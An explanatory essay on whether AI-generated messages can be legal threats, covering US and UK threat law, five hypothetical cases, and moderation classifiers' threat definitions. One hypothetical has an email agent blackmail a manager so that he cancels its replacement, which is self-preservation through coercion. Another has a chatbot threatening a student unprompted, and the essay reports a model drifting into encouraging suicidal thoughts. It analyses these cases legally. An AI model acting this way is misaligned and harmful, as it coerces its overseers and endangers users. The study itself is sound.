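# What should count as a threat when an AI system is the speaker

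## What is a threat, and why is an AI speaker a hard case?

A threat is a message conveying that the speaker, or someone the speaker controls, will harm the target or someone or something the target cares about. Criminal codes punish some threats, and online platforms remove many more. These rules developed for human speakers. AI systems now write letters, hold conversations, send email and make telephone calls, and some of what they produce reads or sounds like a threat. A court usually has to establish something about a person's state of mind before punishing them for such a message. When an AI system produces the message, it is unclear whose state of mind the court should examine, or whether the system has one at all.

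### Threats and their neighbours

Most threats are legal. Tompkinson's *Spoken Threats from Production to Perception* gives the example of a mother who threatens to take away a toy unless her child puts on their shoes. Legislatures outlaw only some threats, chiefly threats of violence and threats used for extortion. US constitutional lawyers use the narrower term "true threat" for threats of unlawful violence, which free-speech law does not protect. "I will send your employer the photographs" is a threat but not a true threat, although a blackmail law may well cover it.

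The words of a threat need not name any harm. Christensen (2019), in *Indirect threats as an illegal speech act*, examined 68 written messages from threat cases in the higher Danish courts and classed three quarters of them as indirect. The full text of one was "2 hours left". The sender was a stalker who had been texting the victim every day or two about "getting" her, and the message is frightening only to someone who knows that. Storey (1995), in *The language of threats*, concluded that defining "threat" without considering context is surprisingly hard, and perhaps impossible.

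The speaker also does not have to mean the threat. In March 2016 Seif Eldin Mustafa hijacked an EgyptAir flight and threatened to blow it up with a belt that turned out to contain no explosives. He could not have carried out the threat, but Tompkinson counts it as valid because the people on board believed it.

The linguist Bruce Fraser, whose definition Christensen quotes, requires the speaker to express three things: an intention to commit an act or see that someone else does, a belief that the act will be bad for the addressee, and an intention to intimidate the addressee by making that known. The third makes the speaker's intention part of the definition, which would decide whether an AI speaker can make a threat before anyone had looked at the evidence. It is safer to define a threat by what the message conveys and treat the speaker's intention as a separate question.

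Several other kinds of speech resemble threats closely enough to cause confusion.

| Kind of speech | Example | What marks it out |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | "I will burn your shop down." | The speaker claims control over the coming harm. |
| Warning | "Two men are planning to burn your shop down, so call the police." | The speaker does not control the harm and does not want it. |
| Prediction | "With wiring like that, your shop will burn down within a year." | The speaker only says what will happen. |
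| Insult | "Your shop is a disgrace and so are you." | The speaker expresses contempt and announces no harm. |
| Incitement | "Go and burn that man's shop down tonight." | The speaker urges other people to do the harm. |
| Encouragement to self-harm | "You should hurt yourself." | The speaker urges the listener to do the harm, to themselves. |

Threats are hardest to distinguish from warnings, because people who threaten often claim afterwards that they were only warning. Ordinary listeners distinguish the two less sharply than linguists do. In an experiment reported in *The Interpretation of Coercive Communication*, whether the punishment would come from the speaker did not affect whether people felt warned. The results suggest that threats are warnings in which the speaker would do the punishing. The distinction still matters morally. In *On the Immorality of Threatening*, Anderson argues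 that a believable bluff is likely to be a different and worse wrong than a deliberately false warning about harm from another source.

The reader of the message may also not be its target. In *Pledging to harm*, Hurt and Grant study texts in which a writer tells one audience about violence planned against someone else, which they call "pledges to harm".

### The ladder of mental states

The mental element of an offence, or mens rea ("guilty mind"), is the state of mind that the offence requires. The *Model Penal Code*, a template that the American Law Institute drafted for US states, defines four such states of mind. To illustrate all four, suppose a man texts his former business partner, "I know where your daughter goes to school," and she takes it as a threat.

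The man acts with purpose if he wants to frighten her or, in the Code's words, if frightening her is his "conscious object". He acts with knowledge if he only wants her to answer her phone but is practically certain that she will take the text as a threat. He is reckless if he means it as a sour joke but sends it despite being aware of a substantial risk that she will take it as a threat. He is negligent if he is unaware of that risk but a reasonable person in his position would have been aware of it.

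Strict liability requires none of these. Suppose the man wrote the text in spring, in answer to her question about who could collect the girl, and a network fault delayed it until autumn, the day after the two fell out. He was not even careless, but a strict-liability rule would still hold him responsible because a threatening message from him reached her. The Code calls this absolute liability and largely confines it to minor violations and to offences in other statutes where the legislature plainly wanted it.

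Proof of a more culpable mental state also satisfies a requirement for a less culpable one, so a prosecutor who needs to show recklessness can do so by proving purpose. If a statute names no mental state, the Code requires at least recklessness. Attaching a condition ("pay me and nothing will happen") does not normally help the speaker, because the Code treats a conditional purpose as a purpose unless the condition removes the harm the law is meant to prevent.

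All these versions of the story concern how the partner will take the words, and none depends on whether the man would ever go near the school. Wording is a poor guide to whether he would. Hurt and Grant compared eight pledges to harm whose writers took no known step to carry them out with six whose writers did. Words for violent acts and their results appeared about 26 times per thousand words in the first group and about 6 times per thousand in the second. The sample is tiny, and two texts supplied many of the violent verbs, so the exact ratio means little, but the result is still a reason not to infer determination from violent language.

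### Objective and subjective tests

A court uses a subjective test to decide whether a speaker acted with purpose, knowledge or recklessness, asking what that particular speaker intended, knew or was aware of. Under an objective test, the court asks how a reasonable person would understand the words, whatever the speaker had in mind.

Negligence is close to an objective test, but the two can give different results, as they do for the delayed text. A reasonable person who received it the day after a quarrel might well read it as a threat, so the sender could be held responsible under a purely objective test. The sender would not be responsible under a negligence rule, because no reasonable sender would have foreseen the delay.

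Countries mix the two approaches. Christensen compares the British Offences Against the Person Act 1861 with section 266 of the Danish Penal Code. Under the British Act, someone who threatens to kill commits an offence only if they intend the other person to fear that the killing will happen. The Danish section covers threats "fit to provoke serious fear". Prosecutors need not show that the victim felt fear, but they must still prove that the defendant intended the crime. In the United States, the Supreme Court settled on recklessness in 2023. *True Threats, Public Safety, and Free Speech* (Birnholtz and Kugler, 2026) explains that the speaker must consciously disregard a substantial risk that others will view the message as threatening violence. *The Mens Rea of True Threats* (2025) argues instead for an objective test when a speaker makes threats repeatedly.

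Both tests have weaknesses even when the speaker is human. The subjective test depends on the speaker's state of mind. Christensen notes that only the speaker has direct access to it, and a defendant has a strong reason to misreport it. Tompkinson cites the linguist Peter Gingiss, who complained that the objective test doesn't define a threat or the grounds on which a reasonable person would interpret a statement as one.

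### How a language model comes to write a threat

A language model is a program trained on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. Given the text so far, it computes how likely each possible next token (a word or part of a word) is. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person chooses an object at the start, but a model may not have chosen one at all. If the player asks it to generate its final answer again, it sometimes names a different object that fits all the earlier replies equally well. A model could produce a threat in the same way, one word after another, with no plan behind it. However, many newer systems write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and that text can contain a plan.

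After initial training, developers train the model further on examples and feedback so that it behaves as a helpful assistant. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes the model from the system, a product that combines one or more models with a chat window, filters and other software. Most AI messages therefore involve a developer who builds the model, a deployer who offers it in a product, and a user who gives it instructions. For example, a shop's customer-service chatbot may run on another company's model.

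Before a conversation starts, the deployer normally gives the model a text that the user doesn't see, describing the character it should play. The model then continues the conversation as that character plausibly would. Shanahan and colleagues point out that the conversation can extend or overwrite this description, so a user can deliberately or accidentally steer the system into a role its designers never intended.

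Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured this drift. They had three models play 275 roles and found a direction in the models' internal activity that tracks how far a model has moved from its default assistant character. The models stayed in character during coding and practical questions but drifted in response to emotional disclosures and questions about their own workings. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, treat even the ordinary assistant as a character the model writes, and leave open whether there is any agency behind the character.

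An agent is an AI system that can act through tools, for instance by sending email or publishing pages. The model writes a command, the surrounding software runs it and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there.

Tools change who an AI system can reach and what it can do. A chatbot's words go to the user, who opened the conversation, whereas an agent's email can reach people who never chose to deal with a machine and may not know that one wrote to them. An agent can also carry out a threat. If it has access to a confidential file and an email account, it can publish the secret it threatens to publish. Shanahan and colleagues warned in 2023 that once a system can use email, social media or a bank account, an act that it merely role-plays has real consequences, and the victim gains little from learning that it was playing a part.

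### Five test cases

Five invented cases cover most of the ways in which an AI system might produce a threat.

In the drafted-letter case, a tenant asks a chatbot to write a letter telling his former landlord that he will smash her windows unless she returns his deposit. The chatbot writes it, and the tenant signs and posts it. The chatbot supplies the wording for a purpose that comes from the tenant.

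In the hostile assistant case, a student asks a chatbot to check an essay, and it replies, "I am going to find you and hurt you." Nobody asked it to write this. The chatbot has no tools and no way to find anyone, so it can't do what it says, but the student may not know that.

The blackmailing agent handles a company's email. The mailbox contains a manager's plan to replace the agent on Friday and evidence that the manager lied about having a degree. The agent writes to the manager that it will inform the board unless he cancels the replacement. It has the means to do so. The message is a threat, but it falls outside the category of true threats because the harm is exposure.

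A user asks an AI system for a horror story with herself as the heroine, and the villain calls her by name and says he is on the stairs with a knife. Out of context, that sentence would be a direct threat. Tompkinson discusses a similar case between people, in which someone says "I'm going to kill you" to a friend during a game of Scrabble and the context makes the words unthreatening. Context is less reliable in role-play than in Scrabble, because a long session can move away from what the user asked for.

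The debt caller is a collection company's voice agent. It tells a debtor that officers will arrest her tomorrow unless she pays today. Neither the agent nor the company commands the police, so on a strict reading this is a false warning. But the debtor will probably believe that the company can have her arrested, and on that understanding the speaker controls the harm.

### Fear without a familiar mind

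Tompkinson distinguishes making a threat, which depends on the speaker's intention, from communicating one, which depends on the hearer taking it as a threat. A speaker may therefore make a threat that nobody recognises, or communicate one without intending to. In one American case, Don Tyner asked Vernon Hyde, "How's David?", referring to Hyde's son. The prosecution said that Tyner meant this as a threat and the defence said that it was only a question, but both assumed that he had meant something.

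The student may feel the same fear at the hostile assistant's words as at the same words from a stranger, and in Tompkinson's terms the threat has then been communicated. It is much harder to say whether anyone made the threat. The definitions in the *Model Penal Code* do not fit a language model well. The Code defines an "act" as a bodily movement and a "person" as a natural person or, where relevant, a corporation. Purpose requires a conscious object, and recklessness requires conscious disregard of a risk. A model has no body and is not a person in this sense, and nobody has shown that it is conscious.

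Some AI threats are more puzzling than others. The drafted letter has an ordinary human mind behind it. There are people behind the debt caller too, but they may have known nothing about this call or what the agent would say in it. The blackmailing agent is stranger because its message serves its apparent goal as well as a human blackmailer's would, whatever is or is not going on inside the model. AEI's *AI speech is protected but not immune from liability*, an essay from an American think tank, argues that the First Amendment does not protect AI output that amounts to a true threat, but treats who the speaker is, and whether that person is at fault, as further legal questions. The recipient may be just as afraid as if a human had sent the message, but the mind that the law would examine may be missing, or may be of a kind for which the law has no settled test.

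## What must courts find in a speaker's mind before words are a threat?

Before a court convicts someone of making a threat, it usually has to decide what the words conveyed to the people who received them and what the speaker had in mind. The US Supreme Court gradually separated these two questions in four cases between 1969 and 2023, all involving human speakers. The separation also matters for machines, because a court can ask what a chatbot's message conveyed even if it doesn't know how to ask what the chatbot had in mind.

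### Watts and Black: which words count

On 27 August 1966 an 18-year-old named Watts joined a discussion of police brutality at a rally beside the Washington Monument. He said he had to report for an army physical on Monday and was not going. If the army ever made him carry a rifle, he added, "the first man I want to get in my sights is L. B. J.", meaning President Lyndon B. Johnson. An army counter-intelligence investigator heard him. A jury convicted Watts under a 1917 statute against "knowingly and willfully" threatening the president.

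In *Watts v. United States* (1969), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction and called Watts's remark "political hyperbole". He had made it during a political debate and made it conditional on an event he vowed would never happen, and both he and the crowd had laughed. The lower court judges had disagreed over whether "willfully" meant that a speaker must intend to carry out the threat. The justices expressed "grave doubts" about the looser reading, which required only an apparent determination to carry it out, but they did not decide the point because the government had first to prove a true threat and had failed to do so.

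Justice Douglas, who agreed with the result, traced the statute back to the English Statute of Treasons, which made it a crime to "compass or imagine" the death of the king. Under that earlier statute the thought was the crime, and prosecutors used the words as proof of it. Douglas retold the story of Walter Walker, who kept an inn named the Crown in the fifteenth century. The authorities hanged, drew and quartered Walker for promising to make his son "heir to the Crown" if the boy behaved.

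American courts now start from the definition of a threat in the Supreme Court's *Virginia v. Black* (2003), which concerned two cross burnings in 1998. In May, Richard Elliott, Jonathan O'Mara and a third man drove onto the property of James Jubilee, Elliott's African-American neighbour, planted a cross and set it on fire. They had no link to the Ku Klux Klan and apparently wanted revenge for Jubilee's complaints about gunfire behind Elliott's house. Jubilee took the cross as "just the first round". In August, Barry Black led a Klan rally in a private field, with the owner's permission, and at the end the group burned a cross at least 25 feet high. Virginia prosecuted Black, Elliott and O'Mara under a statute against burning a cross with intent to intimidate.

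Justice O'Connor wrote for the Court that true threats are statements by which a speaker "means to communicate" a serious intention to use unlawful violence against a particular person or group. The speaker need not intend to carry out the violence, because even a bluff can cause fear and the disruption that follows from it, and a state may ban true threats to protect people from those harms as well as from the violence itself.

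Virginia's statute also treated burning a cross as sufficient evidence of an intent to intimidate. Four justices rejected this rule, according to the official summary of the Supreme Court's *Virginia v. Black*. A cross burning may be intimidation or political speech, and a jury can't tell which without looking at the circumstances. Black's conviction was overturned, and the Court sent the other two cases back to Virginia. The same objection applies to written messages. If the same sentence can be a threat in one setting and lawful speech in another, its wording alone cannot prove what the sender meant.

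The phrase "means to communicate" could require the speaker to intend the words as a threat, or only to intend to say words that other people would reasonably take as one. *The Mens Rea of True Threats* describes the split that followed in the federal appeals courts. The Ninth and Tenth Circuits required proof that the speaker meant to threaten, while most of the others used an objective test.

### Elonis: negligence is not enough

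After his wife left him in 2010, Anthony Elonis began posting violent lyrics on Facebook under the name "Tone Dougie", along with disclaimers that they were fictitious. In one post he adapted a comedy sketch about how it is illegal to say you want to kill the president, replacing the president with his wife. He named the best spot from which to fire a mortar at her house and added a diagram. The details of the house were accurate. Other posts described a massacre in a kindergarten class and cutting the throat of an FBI agent who had visited him. His wife testified that she was "extremely afraid" for her life. Elonis said his writing was therapeutic and that he was following the example of the rapper Eminem.

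Federal law makes it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to transmit across state lines or national borders "any threat to injure the person of another". The statute specifies no mental state. At Elonis's trial, the judge told the jury to ask whether a reasonable person would foresee that readers would take his posts as serious threats, and the prosecutor told them that "it doesn't matter what he thinks". The jury convicted him on four of five counts, and he was sentenced to three years and eight months.

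In *Elonis v. United States* (2015), Elonis argued before the Supreme Court that the word "threat" itself implies an intention to do harm, as several dictionaries seem to suggest. Chief Justice Roberts rejected this argument, writing that the dictionaries describe what a statement conveys, not the mental state of its author. If someone mails an anonymous letter reading "I'm going to kill you" and mistakenly believes the recipient will take it as a joke, the recipient has still received a threat.

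But Roberts did not think sending a threat was enough for a crime. American courts presume that a criminal statute requires a guilty mind even where its text does not mention one, on the principle that "wrongdoing must be conscious to be criminal". Sending a message is wrong here only because the message is threatening, so the defendant must have some awareness that it is threatening.

The government replied that its rule did include a mental state, because a defendant had to know the contents and context of the message. Under that rule, a foreigner who repeated English words without understanding them would not be guilty, nor would a person who mailed a sealed envelope without knowing what was inside. Roberts considered this still a negligence standard, because the jury would take the facts the defendant knew and ask what a reasonable person would have concluded from them, even if the defendant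 had concluded something else.

The Court therefore reversed the conviction. It held that purpose or knowledge is enough under the statute and that negligence is not, but it did not decide whether recklessness is enough or address the First Amendment question. Justice Alito would have held that recklessness is enough. He wrote that a reckless speaker is "not merely careless", because he knows that others could regard his words as a threat and delivers them anyway.

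Justice Thomas, dissenting, would have required less. The defendant would need only to know that he sent the message, know its words, and understand their ordinary meaning in context. Even under this test, Thomas too would acquit the foreigner, as well as a postman who delivers a threatening letter without knowing its contents.

### Counterman: recklessness is required and sufficient

Between 2014 and 2016, Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to Coles Whalen, a musician he had never met. Some were friendly ("good morning sweetheart"), some suggested he was watching her ("Was that you in the white Jeep?"), and some were hostile ("Die"). Whalen never replied. When she blocked him, he opened new accounts. She stopped walking alone and cancelled some of her performances. Colorado convicted him of stalking after its courts applied an objective test to the messages. His sentence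 was four and a half years, according to Howe in *Justices throw out Colorado man's stalking conviction in First Amendment dispute*.

In 2023 the Supreme Court set that judgment aside by seven votes to two. Justice Kagan wrote the majority opinion, joined by Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Alito, Kavanaugh and Jackson. *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a case note in the *Harvard Law Review*, describes two separate steps in her reasoning.

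In Counterman, Kagan began with a point from Elonis, that whether a statement is a threat depends on "what the statement conveys" to the person on the other end, not on its author's mental state. The definition of a true threat had changed accordingly, so that the word "means" now describes the content of the message instead of the speaker's mind. In 2003 a true threat was a statement by which the speaker "means to communicate" an intent to do violence. In Counterman, as *The Mens Rea of True Threats* quotes it, true threats are serious expressions "conveying that a speaker means to" commit unlawful violence.

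A threat in this sense lies outside the First Amendment whatever the speaker was thinking, so Kagan needed another reason to require proof of the speaker's mental state. She reasoned that threat laws can also deter lawful speech. Someone with something heated to say may keep quiet for fear of misjudging whether it is a threat, of a court misjudging it, or of legal costs. American lawyers call this a chilling effect. Requiring proof of a mental state gives such people a margin of safety, and Kagan accepted that some people who send real threats will go free as a result, because the state cannot prove what they were thinking. The requirement protects lawful speakers and is not part of the definition of a threat. It also assumes that the law can frighten speakers into silence, so it is unclear whether it has any purpose when the speaker is a machine.

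Kagan then chose among purpose, knowledge and recklessness by comparing threats with two other kinds of unprotected speech. Incitement requires more than recklessness because it is "a hair's-breadth" from political advocacy. Recklessness is enough for false and damaging statements about public figures. Threats are further from political argument than incitement is, so she thought a recklessness standard protected lawful speakers well enough. The state must now show that the defendant "consciously disregarded a substantial risk" that others would view the messages as threatening violence. The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Decides*, a post on a law professors' blog, stresses that gross carelessness does not qualify, because the speaker must be conscious of the risk. It also predicts that the rule will govern civil claims and restraining orders over threats.

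Justice Sotomayor agreed with the result but for narrower reasons. She treated Counterman's case as a stalking case and accepted recklessness as enough there, because when someone makes repeated unwanted contact, the law is unlikely to punish a single misunderstood remark. She would have left open what mental state other threats require, but she made clear that she saw true threats as "a narrow band of intentional threats", which on the Volokh post's reading means purpose or knowledge. Justice Gorsuch joined her on stalking and on leaving that question open, but not on requiring intent.

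Justice Barrett dissented, joined by Justice Thomas. She argued that neither the social value of a threat nor the injury it can do depends on what the speaker intended, and that an objective test already protects jokes and hyperbole. Her reasonable listener knows the whole factual context, including the speaker's tone, the audience, the medium and the wider exchange, and would not have taken Watts's words as a threat.

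### Objections from both sides

Some critics think that a recklessness standard leads to too many convictions. Sotomayor gave two examples, a drunken joke in bad taste and a pupil who sends violent song lyrics to another pupil. The American Civil Liberties Union described a man whom police jailed over a single Facebook comment. When an activist posted about being choked by a sheriff's deputy, the man replied that it was "time to strike back" and burn down a house. He may have been venting outrage or threatening arson. Anyone who posts in anger to a large audience probably realises that some reader could take it badly, so the rule's protection depends heavily on how large a risk judges regard as "substantial". *The Mens Rea of True Threats* would therefore require knowledge for isolated statements.

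Victims' advocates have the opposite complaint. The *Harvard Law Review* note argues that the Court should never have treated the case as one about threats, because stalking is a pattern of conduct whose individual messages may look harmless. At the hearing, Roberts read out one of Counterman's lines, "Staying in cyber life is going to kill you", and joked that he could not promise he had never said it. The line is mild by itself, but much less so after two years of messages from a stranger whom the recipient has repeatedly blocked. The note warns that stalkers may now defend themselves by claiming they didn't understand how their messages came across. It adds that stalking also silences people. Whalen gave up performances, but the chilling-effect doctrine counts only silence that the state causes.

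Sotomayor did not expect the mental element to hinder stalking prosecutions, and the Court left the lower courts to find out whether it would. The two complaints conflict less than they seem to, because one concerns a single public outburst and the other a long private campaign. *The Mens Rea of True Threats* proposes a rule that distinguishes between these cases, which would address much of both complaints but require courts to decide how many messages make a campaign.

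### Threat offences in the United Kingdom

The British Parliament set a similar mental requirement by statute. Section 181 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* makes it an offence to send a message that conveys a threat of death or serious harm if the sender intends someone who encounters it to fear that the threat will be carried out, or is reckless about whether they will. The section has been in force in England, Wales and Northern Ireland since January 2024. *Sticks and stones and mobile phones*, an article from the barristers' chambers St Philips, explains that threats previously fell under the Malicious Communications Act 1988. The maximum sentence has risen from two years to five.

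The offence is wider than the American category in several ways. Serious harm includes serious financial loss as well as grievous bodily harm, rape and assault by penetration. The frightened person can be anyone who encounters the message, not only the target. The threat can be one that the sender or somebody else would carry out. A person who causes a message to be sent counts as its sender, and may commit the offence with words that someone else created. The provider of the internet service that carries the message does not count as a sender. Higson-Bliss, a legal academic, criticises the offence's conduct and mental elements and argues that it leaves many of its predecessors' problems unsolved.

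The older offence, in the Offences against the Person Act 1861, is narrower. It covers only threats to kill and requires intention, so a prosecutor who can prove only recklessness would have to use section 181 instead.

*Illegal Content Judgements Guidance* (2026), which the British communications regulator Ofcom wrote for online platforms, describes two more offences. The Communications Act 2003 covers "menacing" messages, which create fear or apprehension. The sender must intend the message to be menacing or recognise the risk that a reasonable member of the public will take it that way. In Scotland, a 2010 act covers threatening behaviour that is likely to cause a reasonable person fear or alarm. The Scottish offence also has a mental element, but Ofcom tells platforms that if they have grounds to infer that fear or alarm is likely, they have grounds to infer the mental element too. Platforms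 need only reasonable grounds for such an inference, a much lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt.

Ofcom also points out that recklessness has a different meaning in Scotland. In England and Wales, a reckless person is aware of a risk and takes it unreasonably. In Scotland, a person can be reckless by failing to think about the result at all. This definition still assumes someone who could have thought about the result, so a chatbot with no mind would not be reckless merely because it failed to think.

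| Law | What the message must convey | What the speaker must have in mind |
|---|---|---|
| US constitutional minimum (Counterman) | Unlawful violence, judged objectively and in context | Awareness of a substantial risk that others will view the words as threatening violence |
| US federal threat statute (Elonis) | Kidnapping or injury to a person | Purpose or knowledge is enough and negligence is not; the Court left recklessness open |
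| US federal extortion provisions | Kidnapping, injury to a person, or harm to property or reputation | Intent to extort |
| Online Safety Act 2023, section 181 | Death, grievous bodily harm, rape, assault by penetration or serious financial loss | Intention that someone who encounters the message will fear that the threat will be carried out, or recklessness about this |
| Offences against the Person Act 1861, threats to kill | Killing | Intention that the other person will fear the killing |
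| Communications Act 2003, "menacing" messages | Something that creates fear or apprehension | Intention, or recognition of the risk, that a reasonable member of the public will find it menacing |
| Scottish offence of threatening behaviour (2010) | Something likely to cause a reasonable person fear or alarm | A mental element that platforms may infer from the likely alarm |

### Extortion and blackmail

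Many of the threats people fear most are threats to reveal something, and those fall mainly under the law of extortion and blackmail. In Elonis, the Supreme Court contrasted the federal statute at issue with two neighbouring provisions, one covering threats to kidnap or injure someone and the other covering threats to property or reputation. Both apply only to a person who acts "with intent to extort", that is, to obtain something by means of the threat.

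Extortion therefore depends on the demand. The court asks what the speaker was trying to get, rather than how the speaker expected the recipient to take the words, as it would in an ordinary threat case. Recklessness has no obvious place in that test, since it is hard to imagine someone extorting money by accident. The threatened act may even be lawful. Anyone may normally tell an employer that an employee has lied about a qualification, but offering to keep quiet about the lie in exchange for money is blackmail.

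A threat that comes with a demand is not always a crime. Under section 181 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, a person who threatens serious financial loss has a defence if the threat was used to reinforce a reasonable demand and the person reasonably believed that it was a proper way to do so. Ofcom says of the Scottish offence that threatening court action over a debt someone really owes is likely to be reasonable. Some threats of exposure are criminal even without a demand. The *Online Safety Act* also created an offence in England and Wales of threatening to share an intimate photograph or film of someone, which covers a person who intends the victim to fear that the threat will be carried out.

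A demand also gives a court evidence of the speaker's purpose. Watts's remark was conditional, which helped him because he had vowed that the condition would never be met. "Pay me or I publish" is also conditional, but the recipient can meet the condition, and the demand shows what the sender wants. A court therefore has to infer much less about the sender's purpose than it did with Black's burning cross.

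### The five test cases under these laws

The tenant in the drafted-letter case clearly had the required state of mind. He asked for the threat, signed it and posted it, and under section 181 it doesn't matter that a chatbot composed the words. The harm he threatened is harder to fit within the statutes. The federal statute in Elonis does not apply because broken windows are not an injury to a person, and section 181 covers them only if they amount to serious financial loss. The extortion provision on property is a closer fit, although the tenant will say that he only wanted his own money back. His demand for the deposit may be reasonable, but he could hardly believe that threatening to smash windows was a proper means of reinforcing it. If he had asked for a firm letter and posted the result unread, he would resemble the person with the sealed envelope and would probably not be guilty even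 under Thomas's test.

A court could at least begin with the hostile assistant by asking whether a reasonable student, knowing the context, would take "I am going to find you and hurt you" as a serious expression of an intent to do violence. The answer might depend on whether the student knows that the chatbot has no tools. If the answer is yes, the student has received a threat under the reasoning of Elonis and Counterman.

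A court would struggle to establish the mental element, because no human chose these words or knew of them when they appeared. To find the chatbot itself reckless, the court would have to find that it was conscious of a risk and disregarded it. Thomas's lower standard still requires a speaker who understands the words. The chatbot uses English far better than the foreigner in the example, but people dispute whether a language model's fluent use of words amounts to understanding. Section 181 also requires that a "person" send the message.

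The blackmailing agent threatens exposure, so the law of true threats does not apply, but its message fits the extortion provision on reputation well. Section 181 might also apply if exposure would cost the manager his job and the message conveyed that it would. Extortion requires intent, the most demanding kind of mental element, but the evidence of intent is stronger here than in the other machine cases because the message contains both the demand and the consequence of refusing it. The prosecutor still lacks a defendant, because the company did not want to blackmail its own manager and a court cannot convict the agent, which is not a person. A court would also have to decide whether staying in operation is the kind of gain that extortion law covers, since extortionists usually want money or property.

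On the first question, the horror-story villain's words do not convey a threat, for much the same reason that Watts's remark did not. The user asked for a frightening story about herself, and she knows that the man on the stairs is part of it. Alito observed in Elonis that listeners are unlikely to take song lyrics performed for an audience as a real threat, but he also warned against protecting real threats presented as art. A court might find that the story conveyed a threat if the villain began to use the name of her street and continued after she had asked the system to stop. The mental element would still be missing, as it was with the hostile assistant.

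Arrest by the police is not unlawful violence, so the debt caller makes no true threat. Section 181 would not require the company to control the police, but it does require a threat of one of its listed serious harms, and arrest is not on the list. The broader British offences come closer to covering the call. A false warning of arrest is likely to alarm a reasonable person, and it is much harder to defend as reasonable than a warning of court action over a real debt. The prosecutor must still find someone with the required mental state, and Ofcom's guidance on bots focuses on the person who controls them. A manager who never considered what the voice agent might tell debtors is not reckless in England, because he was unaware of the risk, but in Scotland his failure to think about it might be enough.

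## How do moderation classifiers define a threat?

Courts rule on few threats and can take years to decide one case. Online platforms and AI companies have to sort huge numbers of messages, often in a fraction of a second, so they use classifiers, programs that assign a text to a category such as "threat" or give it a score for that category. Perspective API, a free classifier service from a Google subsidiary, handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, according to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). A classifier works from the text and sometimes the conversation around it. It has no evidence of what the sender was thinking, and usually none of any history between the sender and recipient.

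### Building a threat classifier

Developers write a definition of the category, then ask people which of a large number of texts fit it. Jigsaw's *Research*, a web page from the company behind Perspective, describes a set of about 160,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, which some 5,000 crowd-workers rated. For *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025), from the chip company NVIDIA, twelve annotators labelled conversations between people and chatbots. Each item received at least three labels, and the annotators agreed about 74% of the time.

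Next, the developers train a model to reproduce the labels. A classifier like Perspective learns from the labelled examples alone, so the written definition affects it only through the labels people chose. Those labels don't always follow the definition. Jigsaw publicly defined a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to make people leave the discussion. Hartmann and colleagues point out that its labelling instructions let annotators apply the label to comments that met only one of those two conditions.

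Many newer classifiers are "guard models", language models trained to classify text. The deployer writes a prompt containing a list of forbidden categories, followed by the conversation, and the model outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and lists the categories that the text violates. The deployer can change the categories without retraining the model, so whoever writes the prompt chooses the definition of a threat, as Hartmann and colleagues observe.

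Most classifiers also produce a score between 0 and 1. For a guard model, *Llama Guard 3 8B* describes using the probability that the first token of the answer is "unsafe". The score is the model's confidence that the text belongs in the category, not a measure of how dangerous the sender is or how often texts with that score turn out to be harmful. For example, Jigsaw adjusted Perspective's scores on a dataset in which half the texts were toxic, a much larger share than on real forums.

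Finally, someone has to choose a cut-off. If a site removes every comment that scores 0.7 or more for threat, a comment at 0.69 stays up. Lowering the cut-off raises recall (the share of real threats that the classifier finds) but usually lowers precision (the share of flagged texts that are real threats). Jigsaw's *How it Works* leaves each site to decide what a score should trigger. Researchers who used Perspective often chose a cut-off such as 0.7 without reporting or justifying it.

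### Five current definitions

Perspective has a separate score for threats. It counts a text as a threat if it "describes an intention to inflict pain, injury, or violence" against an individual or group, according to the definition reproduced in the documentation of garak, a program that tests language models for weaknesses. Perspective still runs as of early December 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service.

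OpenAI offers a free moderation service with thirteen categories, none of them for threats alone. The closest is "harassment/threatening", which covers "harassment content that also includes violence or serious harm towards any target". A matching category covers hateful content directed at groups defined by race, religion and similar characteristics. A text must therefore be harassing or hateful to count as threatening. The "violence" category covers anything that depicts death, violence or injury, so it includes war novels as well as threats.

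Threatening harassment is also the category on which this classifier does worst. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports a score of 0.637 for it, compared with 0.875 for violence. The score combines precision and recall across all possible cut-offs, and a perfect score is 1. Scores tend to be lower for categories that are rare in the test data, which may explain part of the gap. The tests date from September 2024.

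Llama Guard 4, a guard model from Meta, has no threat category. NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b*, which documents a hosted version, lists "threats" and "intimidation" as examples of non-violent crimes. A response violates the policy if it would "enable, encourage, or endorse" such crimes. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* has a sample description of the same category that includes fraud, arson, drug offences and hacking but doesn't mention threats. So whether an installation of Llama Guard has a written rule on threats depends on which description the deployer used.

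NVIDIA's Aegis 2.0 list has a category named "Threat", alongside "Violence" and "Harassment". The company's *Model Overview* shows the prompt for a guard model it trained on the Aegis data, where the entry for this category is just the word "Threat". The model's interpretation therefore depends on its labelled examples and ordinary usage. The documentation for Promptfoo, a testing tool, describes the category as "direct or indirect threats of harm", but that wording is not NVIDIA's.

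Llama Guard's categories derive from a list of twelve hazards that MLCommons, a non-profit consortium, maintains for its AILuminate safety benchmark. In that list, threats are also only an example under non-violent crimes, and the test is again whether a response would enable, encourage or endorse them.

| Classifier or list | Separate threat category | Whose text it labels |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | Yes | Any short text; Jigsaw built it for people's comments |
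| OpenAI moderation | Only as a branch of harassment and of hate | The user's input and the model's output, each with its own scores |
| Llama Guard 4 | No; threats may appear under non-violent crimes | The last message from the user or from the model, as the deployer chooses |
| Aegis 2.0 | Yes, though the guard model's prompt does not define it | The user's message and the model's response, each with its own rating |
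| MLCommons hazard list | No; threats appear under non-violent crimes | The model's response to a single prompt |

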